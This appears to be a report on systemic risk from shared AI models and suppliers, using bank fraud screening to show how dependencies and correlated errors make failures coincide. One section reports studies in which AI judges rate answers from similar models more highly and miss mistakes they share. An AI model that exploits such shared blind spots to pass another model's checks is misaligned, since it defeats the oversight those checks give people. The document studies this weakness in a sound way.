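A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. It is useful for updating estimates as new information arrives. Normally, the bank's fallback has a 1 percent chance of being down. If the main tool has just failed and the two share a host, there is a 20 percent chance that the host caused the failure, and the chance that the fallback is also down rises to about 21 percent. The fallback is therefore much less reliable when the bank needs it. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

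System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for harm that can occur even when no part breaks. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they get. For each control action, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, came when it should not, came too early or too late, stopped too soon, or went on too long. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might behave in any of these ways.

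In the example, two banks' fraud tools might each treat a rise in blocked payments at the other bank as a sign of fraud, so each blocks more payments in response to the other. Both tools are working as designed, so a fault tree built from component failures would probably miss the problem. STPA can find it, but only if the analyst has put both banks in the same diagram. The method has many uses, and researchers have applied it to a financial settlement system. It does not produce probabilities, so an analyst who needs to rank the scenarios has to combine it with another method.

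### Where a scenario about one model ends

Suppose the developer of the bank's main model writes its own scenario. An update causes the model to flag ordinary payments as suspicious, the fraud tool blocks thousands of them, customers complain, and the developer restores the previous version. The scenario is reasonable, but it stops at the bank's customers. Some of the blocked payments were wages, and others were due at a second bank that uses no AI and was counting on the money to pay a third. The developer has no information about these debts, and it doesn't know whether a competitor's model is making the same mistake at other banks that day.

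The European Commission's Code partly addresses this difficulty. Its safety chapter applies to models and excludes the AI systems that companies build from them, but signatories accept that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which others may put the model. They also recognise the value of cooperating with the companies that license or modify it. This extends the assessment from the developer to the product, but does not make anyone responsible for assessing all the products together.

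The Act's definition has a similar effect. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes the spread it covers as vertical, from a model to the services built on it, which leaves little room for contagion from one bank to another. The paper cites other scholars who find that the Act's concepts deal mostly with small or middle-sized parts of a system.

The legal scholars Philipp Hacker and Lilian Edwards and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh propose four levels at which AI can create systemic risk.

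| Level | How the risk arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations adopt the same model or platform | One biased model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Multiple models | Several models fail in similar or connected ways | Trading models built on similar data all sell during a period of stress |
| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or reinforces what a model produces | X users made sexual images of people without their consent with the Grok model, and the platform spread them |
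| Model and institution | A public body or financial firm builds a model into important decisions | Police send patrols where a model trained on biased records predicts crime |

A developer can assess much of the single-model level if it knows its customers. It would need data from its competitors to assess the multiple-model level. The platform or institution holds much of the information needed for the other two levels. A model's tendency to invent facts does different damage in a private chat than at the top of a search page that millions of people read, even if the error rate is the same.

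These levels sort risks but do not measure them, and they overlap. If ten banks build the same model into their lending, the risk belongs both to the single-model level and to the level of model and institution. An assessor can still use the levels to check which ones a scenario has left out.

### Mapping dependencies step by step

A dependency map records which suppliers each organisation needs to operate. It should start from a specific hazard, because a model that stops answering, a model that answers wrongly and a cloud host that goes offline each affect a different set of users. For example, a supervisor counting how many of a country's twenty banks would lose their fraud screening could get a different number for each hazard.

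The supervisor begins with direct users. Six banks have contracts with the developer of Model A, which their purchasing departments can easily confirm. If the map ended here, a failure of Model A would appear to affect 30 percent of the banks.

The next step is to ask software vendors what they have built their products on. Five more banks buy fraud software from a company that sends its difficult cases to Model A, which brings the total to eleven. These banks may not know this, since only the vendor's name appears on the invoice. European data-protection law helps somewhat, because a vendor that handles personal data needs its customers' authorisation before passing the data to another processor, and many vendors publish lists of these subcontractors. But the lists do not show which product uses which model, or what happens if the model is unavailable.

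The supervisor next maps the cloud hosts. Four other banks use Model B, from a rival developer, but its servers are in the same group of data centres as Model A's. A fault in those data centres would stop screening at all fifteen banks, whereas a fault in one model would affect only the banks that use it. The supervisor needs to record the location of the servers as well as the host's name, because one host may run many separate sites. The map should also include login services, payment for computing time and the directories that computers use to find each other, because a failure in any of these can make a working model unreachable.

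Shared data is easier to overlook because it often causes errors without an outage. Two of the seventeen banks run their own fraud software without an outside model, but they buy the same daily list of suspicious accounts as the other fifteen. If the list wrongly includes a large employer, all seventeen banks will block its payments while every computer works normally. A map of suppliers will also miss similarities between models from different developers.

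The last step is to examine the fallbacks. Of the fifteen banks that use the shared data centres, nine say they have an alternative, so only six appear unprotected. When the supervisor traces the nine alternatives as it traced the main tools, it finds that six run in the same data centres, so twelve banks in total would have no screening.

| What fails | Banks affected on a first count | Banks affected after tracing |
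|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 lose their main tool | 11 lose their main tool |
| Shared data centres | 6 have no screening | 12 have no screening |
| List of suspicious accounts | 2 banks' own software makes errors | 17 banks block the wrong payments |

Two rival AI services can depend on the same supplier even when that supplier is not part of the product either one sells. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up internet traffic for a large share of the world's websites, sent out an oversized configuration file that crashed its own software. Many people then lost access to both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. An office that subscribed to one as a backup for the other had no protection against this fault. Cloudflare restored most traffic after about three hours and had fixed the remaining problems in under six.

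Even a fallback with separate suppliers may be too small. If eleven banks switch from Model A to Model B in the same hour, Model B's developer may not have enough servers for them all. A bank that plans to fall back on its staff may have too few of them. If it screens 200,000 payments a day and each employee can check 100, it would need 2,000 people. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for testing the fallback by switching the main tool off.

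The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen gave companies similar advice in a November 2026 report. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), they recommend mapping AI dependencies beyond direct suppliers and testing whether critical work could continue during a disruption, whether staff could override the AI's decisions, and whether the company could switch to an alternative. The map will need regular updates because a vendor can change its model or host without its customers noticing.

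### How concentrated the suppliers are

Authorities agree that many organisations rely on a few AI suppliers, but they have surprisingly few figures on this. Some of the most useful come from a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. About a third of the firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers. The three most common suppliers made up 73 percent of those named for cloud services, 44 percent for models (up from 18 percent in 2022) and 33 percent for data. These are shares of the suppliers named, so they do not measure how much work each supplier does or how badly a firm would suffer without it. The figures are also two years old, and the market has changed quickly.

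Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. Several well-known AI developers rent capacity from these companies, so there may appear to be more variety among models than among the suppliers of the computers they run on. Raconteur, a British business publication, quotes minutes in which members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium attribute concentration to the "underlying characteristics of AI provision", especially in models and computing, where alternatives can be scarce. If they are right, a bank cannot solve the problem simply by looking for other suppliers.

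The European Central Bank (ECB) returned to the subject in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*. In the foreword, vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" adds to the operational risks of companies and public authorities. The same issue contains a longer study, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that financial firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, such as credit scoring at one and portfolio management at another. They can also be exposed indirectly, through borrowers whose businesses depend on AI.

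The study's figures mostly show how many firms use AI. About 20 percent of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, roughly 6.5 percentage points more than the year before. EconoTimes reports that the surveys behind such figures use different definitions, questions and groups of firms, so their results cannot be compared directly. Adoption is also a poor measure of dependence, because a company whose staff draft emails with a chatbot and a company whose chatbot approves loans both count as users. Anthropic's records of conversations on its Claude website offer one sign that the second kind of use is growing. The share of task-oriented conversations in which people handed over the whole task rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August. The ECB study calls for better data and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

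The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, had reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. It reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked common definitions and comparable data. It discussed indicators of how critical a service is to the firms that use it, how concentrated its suppliers are, and how easily firms could replace them. Market share measures only concentration. A large supplier that a bank can replace in an afternoon is less of a concern than a smaller one that would take a year to replace.

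The EU already has something close to a dependency map for finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. For important functions, they must also record the subcontractors further down the chain. Supervisors collect the registers and use them to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole sector. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks can also obtain those two companies' models through cloud companies on the list.

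The register misses some of the ways banks depend on AI. It is built from contracts, so a bank that downloads a model's published weights and runs them on its own machines may have no contract to record. The register also doesn't show when an employee pastes a client's accounts into a chatbot through a personal subscription. Finally, it covers only the financial sector, but banks also depend on telephone networks, electricity companies and large borrowers, which have their own AI suppliers.

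The Zurich and St. Gallen report likewise treats shared suppliers separately from similar failures in unconnected systems. It also sorts AI risks by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread, from limited losses that ordinary insurance can cover to systemic ones whose causes and scale are almost impossible to determine in advance. The evidence is 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so the report mainly reflects how one insurer thinks about its exposure. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study does not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. Still, an insurer has a strong reason to look for hidden links between its customers, since a single fault could lead them all to claim at once.

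### Two outages that tested the map

In 2003 the security specialist Dan Geer and six colleagues published a warning about Microsoft Windows. They argued that because most of the world's computers ran Windows, most were open to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They expected the danger to come from attackers exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's software.

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers around the world crashed together because of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Microsoft had not written the code, and there had been no attack. The update was a routine one, meant to help CrowdStrike's software recognise new threats, but it made the software look for a 21st item of data where only 20 existed. Because the software ran in the innermost part of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. About 8.5 million devices failed, a figure that Cueto also gives. Airlines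 cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

Geer and his colleagues were partly right. The update did not crash computers running Apple's system or Linux, so the shared operating system was necessary, but it was far from sufficient. By Microsoft's estimate, the 8.5 million devices that crashed were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. A computer crashed only if it ran Windows, had CrowdStrike's software, and was online during the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the update. A fault tree would join these conditions with an AND gate. A map of operating systems would have overstated the number of machines at risk about a hundredfold without showing which ones they were. Those machines belonged disproportionately to large organisations that could afford good security software, which is why such a small share did so much damage.

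Repair took much longer than the 78 minutes. A crashed computer could not stay on long enough to download the corrected file, so in many cases somebody had to restart it in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours of work. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of its Windows software was running again by 25 July, six days after the update. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its American competitors recovered sooner from the same fault. A map that lists only suppliers would not show this difference. It would be more useful if it also recorded how each organisation would restore its systems. It would also help to record who decides when updates arrive, since CrowdStrike sent this one to everybody at once.

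The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began in a single region, a group of data centres in northern Virginia. Two automated processes that maintained internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases interfered with each other and left the database without an address. The database was undamaged, but other computers could not find it. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers, which relied on the database, had built up a backlog, and further faults followed. Amazon needed about 15 hours in total to return its services to normal.

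Many of those affected did not know they depended on Virginia. Customers of British banks, including Lloyds and Halifax, had trouble reaching their accounts. Users of the messaging service Signal, some of whom had chosen it to avoid large technology companies, discovered that it ran partly on Amazon's servers. Owners of an internet-connected mattress could not change its temperature. Even companies that kept their data in another Amazon region could have problems, because some of Amazon's worldwide functions, such as changing user permissions, relied on the Virginia site. A company might therefore have spread its work across two regions and listed both correctly, but still have had a single point of failure.

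AI providers have had similar trouble. In June 2025 a routine update cut off many of OpenAI's servers from its network, and ChatGPT failed or responded slowly for much of a day. In all these cases, users could see that something had stopped, and engineers could return to a working state. A model that gives subtly wrong answers might stay in service for months before anyone noticed. If the flaw had been there since training, the developer would have no sound version to restore, and every customer would need a different model at the same time.

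## Measuring whether failures will coincide

A dependency map can show that eleven banks rely on the same model, but not how often their fraud screening would fail on the same day. Testing each model separately does not show this either, just as testing two alarm clocks one at a time would not show that a fault in their shared socket stops both. To find out, an assessor has to give all the models the same cases and record which cases each model gets wrong.

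### Ten banks with the same failure rate

Suppose ten banks screen payments with AI, and each bank's screen fails on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that six particular banks fail on the same day is 0.01 to the sixth power, or one in a trillion. There are 210 ways to choose six banks out of ten, so six or more would fail together on about 2 days in 10 billion, or once in about 13 million years.

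Now suppose that six of the banks share a model, and that faults in this model cause half of each bank's failures. The model then fails on 0.5 percent of days, so all six banks fail together at least that often, or almost twice a year. Each bank still fails on 1 percent of days, and the average number of failures across the ten banks is the same as before. A supervisor who counts failures per bank or per year will therefore see nothing unusual, and needs a record of which banks failed on which days to detect the difference.

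### Why adding models helps less and less

Correlation, usually written ρ (rho), measures how closely two errors move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. Suppose a bank averages N models' predictions of tomorrow's withdrawals. Each model's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely it varies, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ.

The variance of a sum of errors includes the variance of each error, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each error paired with each of the others. That makes N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. To turn the sum into an average, the bank divides it by N, which divides the variance by N²:

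Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

As N grows, the first term in the last bracket shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same. If ρ is 0.2, ten models reduce the variance to 28 percent of a single model's, compared with 10 percent if they were independent. A hundred models reduce it to about 21 percent. The variance can't fall below ρσ², which is 20 percent of a single model's, because all the models share that part of the error.

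Researchers often convert this result into an effective number of independent models, N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. When ρ is 0.2, ten models are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or five.

The effective number describes the error of an average, so it can be a poor guide to the chance that many models fail at once. In the ten-bank example, the six banks that share a model have a correlation of about 0.5 with one another and none with the rest, so the average over all pairs is about 0.17. Suppose instead that nine of the banks form three groups of three, and that each group shares a model that causes 83 percent of its failures. The average correlation is still about 0.17, and each bank still fails on 1 percent of days. But six banks now fail together only when two groups happen to fail on the same day, about 1 day in 4,900.

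Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar problem among AI judges, which are models that assess other models' answers. When errors clustered in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable. An assessor therefore needs to know both the average correlation and which models fail together.

Before the financial crisis, mistakes about how defaults were correlated made some securities look much safer than they were. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate the problem using an example of two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim bears the first default, so the senior claim loses money only if both bonds default.

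If the two bonds default independently, the senior claim fails 1 percent of the time, a tenth as often as either bond. If they always default together, it fails 10 percent of the time, as often as either bond. When the correlation between defaults is ρ, the probability that the senior claim fails is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of only 0.2 raises it to 2.8 percent, almost three times the figure for independent defaults. The expected number of defaults is the same in every case, so an analyst could estimate a pool's average losses well and still misjudge its senior claims. Banks also pooled the riskier claims from many such pools and divided them again, which magnified any error in the assumed correlation.

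### Programs from separate teams

Engineers were testing whether failures are independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The method is most valuable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Nancy Leveson later developed STPA.

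Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program that used radar data to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

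Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of them. If these two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same test.

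Programmers who had never met found the same parts of the problem difficult. Some of their shared mistakes came from misunderstanding geometry. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student handled only one of the two ways this can happen.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had tested one small program and originally concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless.

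Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software on their own. They gave the original specification to 23 models and asked each for one version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million further tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail on the same test 115 times, but this happened 429 times. Many of the faulty programs contained the same error about the smallest circle enclosing three points, regardless of which language they were written in or which company's system wrote them.

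Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 when Ron and colleagues combined them in every possible group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total for all 48. The worst group of three still failed on 419 tests, the same number on which two or more programs in each language failed together, so voting seems to have removed only the mistakes that programs didn't share.

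Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models, most of them small or older, on a wider range of tasks comprising 224 programming problems. A vote among five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

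### Mistakes that language models share

Most evidence on language models comes from tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers already collected by two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from the company Hugging Face had 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford University's Helm had 71 models answering 14,042. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the paper measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

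Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. They picked the same one 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random choices.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to make more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two, so a map of suppliers would have shown them as separate models.

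Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a different way. They started from an existing formula:

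Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so chance agreement is 82 percent. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions, they agree 9 percentage points more than chance, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

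They then had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this, because good models resemble good judges. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge, for instance, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

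A bank that uses one model to check another therefore has less protection than it may think, because the checker is likely to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

Newer models share mistakes too. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Each model made only about 30 errors, so the correlation estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.68.

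*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

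Two other studies applied similar measures to practical tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product descriptions for online shops. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found in earlier research on human forecasters.

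| Group of models | Average error correlation | Effective number of independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges based on five small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 judges of product descriptions | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine judges from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three highly capable judges from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

A group with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any one of them did alone, whereas Kohli's nine did no better, or did worse, than the best single judge. Greater independence also does not always make a group more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that small models shared few mistakes with the most capable ones, so adding five small models to six capable ones doubled the effective number. On one set of questions, this mixed group was right 91.5 percent of the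 time, while the three capable models from different companies reached 93.3 percent without the others. On another set, the mixed group did better, at 71.3 percent against 68 percent.

### The choice of baseline

To say that models fail together too often, an assessor needs an expected number of joint failures for comparison. This number can greatly change the result. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 419 joint failures were 17 times the expected number among Python programs, where individual failure rates implied 24, and 155 times the number among Pascal programs, where they implied fewer than 3.

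Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that measurements of this kind depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Their first concern is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models answer every easy question correctly but each miss 40 percent of the hard ones, independently of each other. Each model is wrong on 20 percent of the test, so an analyst who looks only at overall accuracy would expect both to be wrong on 4 percent of the questions. They will both be wrong on 8 percent, even though they share no special weakness.

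Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

Probability of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d reflects how easy the question is, and a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ converts the result into a probability. Only agreement beyond what these estimates predict counts as excess. Allowing for difficulty substantially reduced most of the excess agreement and made some of it slightly negative.

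This could mean that the models are more independent than earlier studies suggested, but the method can also miss shared weaknesses. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess agreement, although these models probably have a great deal in common. If every model in a group misses a question because of a shared weakness, the method treats the question as hard. When the researchers added models from other companies, some of which answered those questions correctly, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models being compared share the same weaknesses. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of joint failure.

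In the Hugging Face data, models formed two clusters that matched their origins better than their skills, which the researchers took as evidence of some monoculture. In the Helm data, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to work.

To avoid this circularity, difficulty can be measured without using the models under test. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed about each question. On the main set of questions, difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the nine judges' accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues used small models' errors to measure difficulty for the capable models. After accounting for difficulty this way, the correlation among the capable models barely changed on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. These results suggest that difficulty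 does not fully explain why models fail together, although a question that is easy for people or small models could still be hard for the most capable ones.

The format of a test can also create correlations that have little to do with knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied 24 models and found that the strongest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, came from a tendency to choose certain answer letters. When Ali moved the answers to different letters, the pattern followed the letters. The pattern depended mostly on one small model, and the result changed considerably without it.

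Some of this dispute does not matter to a supervisor. Knight and Leveson observed that, in operation, it makes no difference why programs fail on the same input. If six banks stop screening payments on the same day, the immediate damage is the same whether their models share a flaw or the payments were unusually hard to classify. The cause matters when the supervisor chooses a remedy. Replacing a flawed model may help, but if the payments are hard for every model, the banks will need another kind of safeguard.

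An assessor should therefore first report how often two, three or more models failed on the same case, and which models they were. These counts need no baseline. The assessor should then give the numbers expected under at least two baselines, one that allows only for accuracy and one that also allows for difficulty, and explain any large difference between them. The assessor should also say why these models and test cases are suitable, and whether the result changes when some of them are left out. A test of general knowledge, for example, is weak evidence about fraud screening, and the banks' own past payments would be a better test.

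### Calm days and bad days

Even a good measurement can mislead if it comes from a calm period. Suppose the ten banks now use ten different models. On 99 percent of days, each screen has a 0.5 percent chance of failing. On the remaining 1 percent, frightened customers move their money in unusual ways, and each screen has a 50 percent chance of failing. On any given day, the screens fail independently.

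Each bank still fails on about 1 percent of days overall, but six or more now fail together on about 1 day in 265. An assessor who tested the models only on calm days would find no correlation. An assessor with data from both calm and bad days would also find none if they treated the bad days as "difficult questions" and adjusted for them, because that would remove the days that matter most.

Mortgage analysts had a similar problem before 2007. While house prices were rising, a borrower who lost a job could usually sell the house and repay the loan. The remaining defaults came mostly from misfortunes that struck households separately. When prices fell across the country, many borrowers could no longer repay by selling, so defaults that had looked largely unrelated began to occur together.

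There is still little direct evidence that AI failures coincide more under unusual conditions. Nogueira and colleagues ran AI-written programs on ordinary tests and on edge cases, such as the largest inputs a program has to accept. Their measure of shared failures, which is 0 when failures overlap as much as they would if they were independent, averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. However, the measure also rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, which may explain much of the increase.

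Theory also gives reason to expect shared failures in rare situations. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that if a rare group is missing from shared training data, every model trained on that data may fail on that group, however accurate the models are otherwise. The same reasoning applies to rare events. If a certain kind of bank run occurs on 1 day in 1,000 and the training data cover 1,000 randomly chosen days, there is a 37 percent chance that the data contain no example. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would take about 4,600 days of data. Training several models on the same data with different random settings would not supply the missing example.

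Waiting for joint failures to appear is impractical. In the example where six banks share a model and fail together on 1 day in 200, a 90-day trial has a 64 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Even then, an assessor could not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a true rate as high as about 1 day in 30. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argued that when lives depend on software and failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separate programs fail independently. An assessor can learn more by testing the models on records of past crises or on simulated crises, in which failures should be common enough to count.

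## Judging whether shared models do harm

An assessor who knows how often models fail together must still judge whether failing together is worse than failing separately. That depends on how the damage grows with the number of failures at once. In the earlier example, ten banks' fraud screens each fail on 1 percent of days. They fail independently or, if all ten banks share a model, always together. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases.

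If each failure does the same damage whatever happens at the other banks, the average damage is also the same with a shared model as with independent screens. If a single failure closes a payment system that all ten banks use, the shared model is far better, because it closes the system on 1 percent of days, compared with 9.6 percent for independent screens. But if the other banks can cover for one or two that fail, and serious damage begins only when most are down, the shared model is far worse, because it causes that damage on 1 percent of days and independent screens would almost never cause it.

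### Safer banks, riskier system

Finance often resembles the last case. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) start from the observation that economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail at once. They show that a bank can lower its own risk of failure by spreading its investments, but if many banks spread them in the same way, the chance of several failing together can rise.

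Suppose two banks can invest in two unrelated assets. In any year, each asset has an 8 percent chance of losing 30 percent of its value and a 2 percent chance of losing 60 percent. A bank fails if its investments lose more than 25 percent of their value. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1 percent.

Now suppose each bank divides its money equally between the two assets. If one asset falls 30 percent and the other holds its value, each bank loses only 15 percent and survives. A bank fails only if at least one asset loses 60 percent or both lose 30 percent, which has a 4.6 percent chance of happening. Each bank has more than halved its risk of failure. But because the banks now hold the same investments, whenever one fails the other does too, so the chance of both failing has risen from 1 percent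 to 4.6 percent.

Whether the change is for the worse depends on how much damage a double failure does. In this example, the two arrangements do equal harm on average if a double failure is five times as damaging as a single one. The public is better off with the safer banks if the ratio is lower, and with the banks that hold different assets if it is higher. The same calculation applies if two banks replace their own unreliable fraud tools with a better shared one. An assessor who reports only that joint failures have become more likely leaves out that single failures have become less likely.

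In the model systems that Beale and colleagues studied, the expected cost of multiple failures depends largely on how much risk the banks carry and how much their holdings differ. A supervisor can estimate both from the exposures of individual banks. But each bank, looking only at its own safety, has no reason to care whether its holdings differ from those of other banks.

### A better algorithm that makes both firms worse off

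A shared algorithm can also do harm without a shock or disproportionate damage. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

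In a small example, three candidates would be worth 100, 50 and 0 points to a firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides the probability of a recruiter's ranking by 2, and that of the algorithm's ranking by 2.2. This is the Mallows model, one of two standard models of noisy rankings that the paper uses. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm 60 percent of the time. The table gives the points a firm can expect, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

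| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm than with its own recruiters, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 61.9 points, slightly less than the 62.1 it would have got if both had kept their own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

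The loss arises because nobody checks the shared ranking. If the algorithm puts the best candidate last, which happens 12.4 percent of the time, neither firm hires that person. A single recruiter makes this mistake more often. But when the first firm's recruiter passes over the best candidate, the second firm's recruiter makes a fresh judgement, so both miss that person only 11.6 percent of the time.

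The paper states the general condition for this advantage. Let σ be the first firm's ranking and π an independent one of equal accuracy, with subscripts for the value of the candidate in each place. The second firm does better with the independent ranking if

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

The condition requires that when the two rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first candidate on a list is still worth more, on average, than the second. An independent ranking gives the second firm its first choice only when the rankings disagree. If they agree, the firm has to take its second choice whether its ranking is independent or shared.

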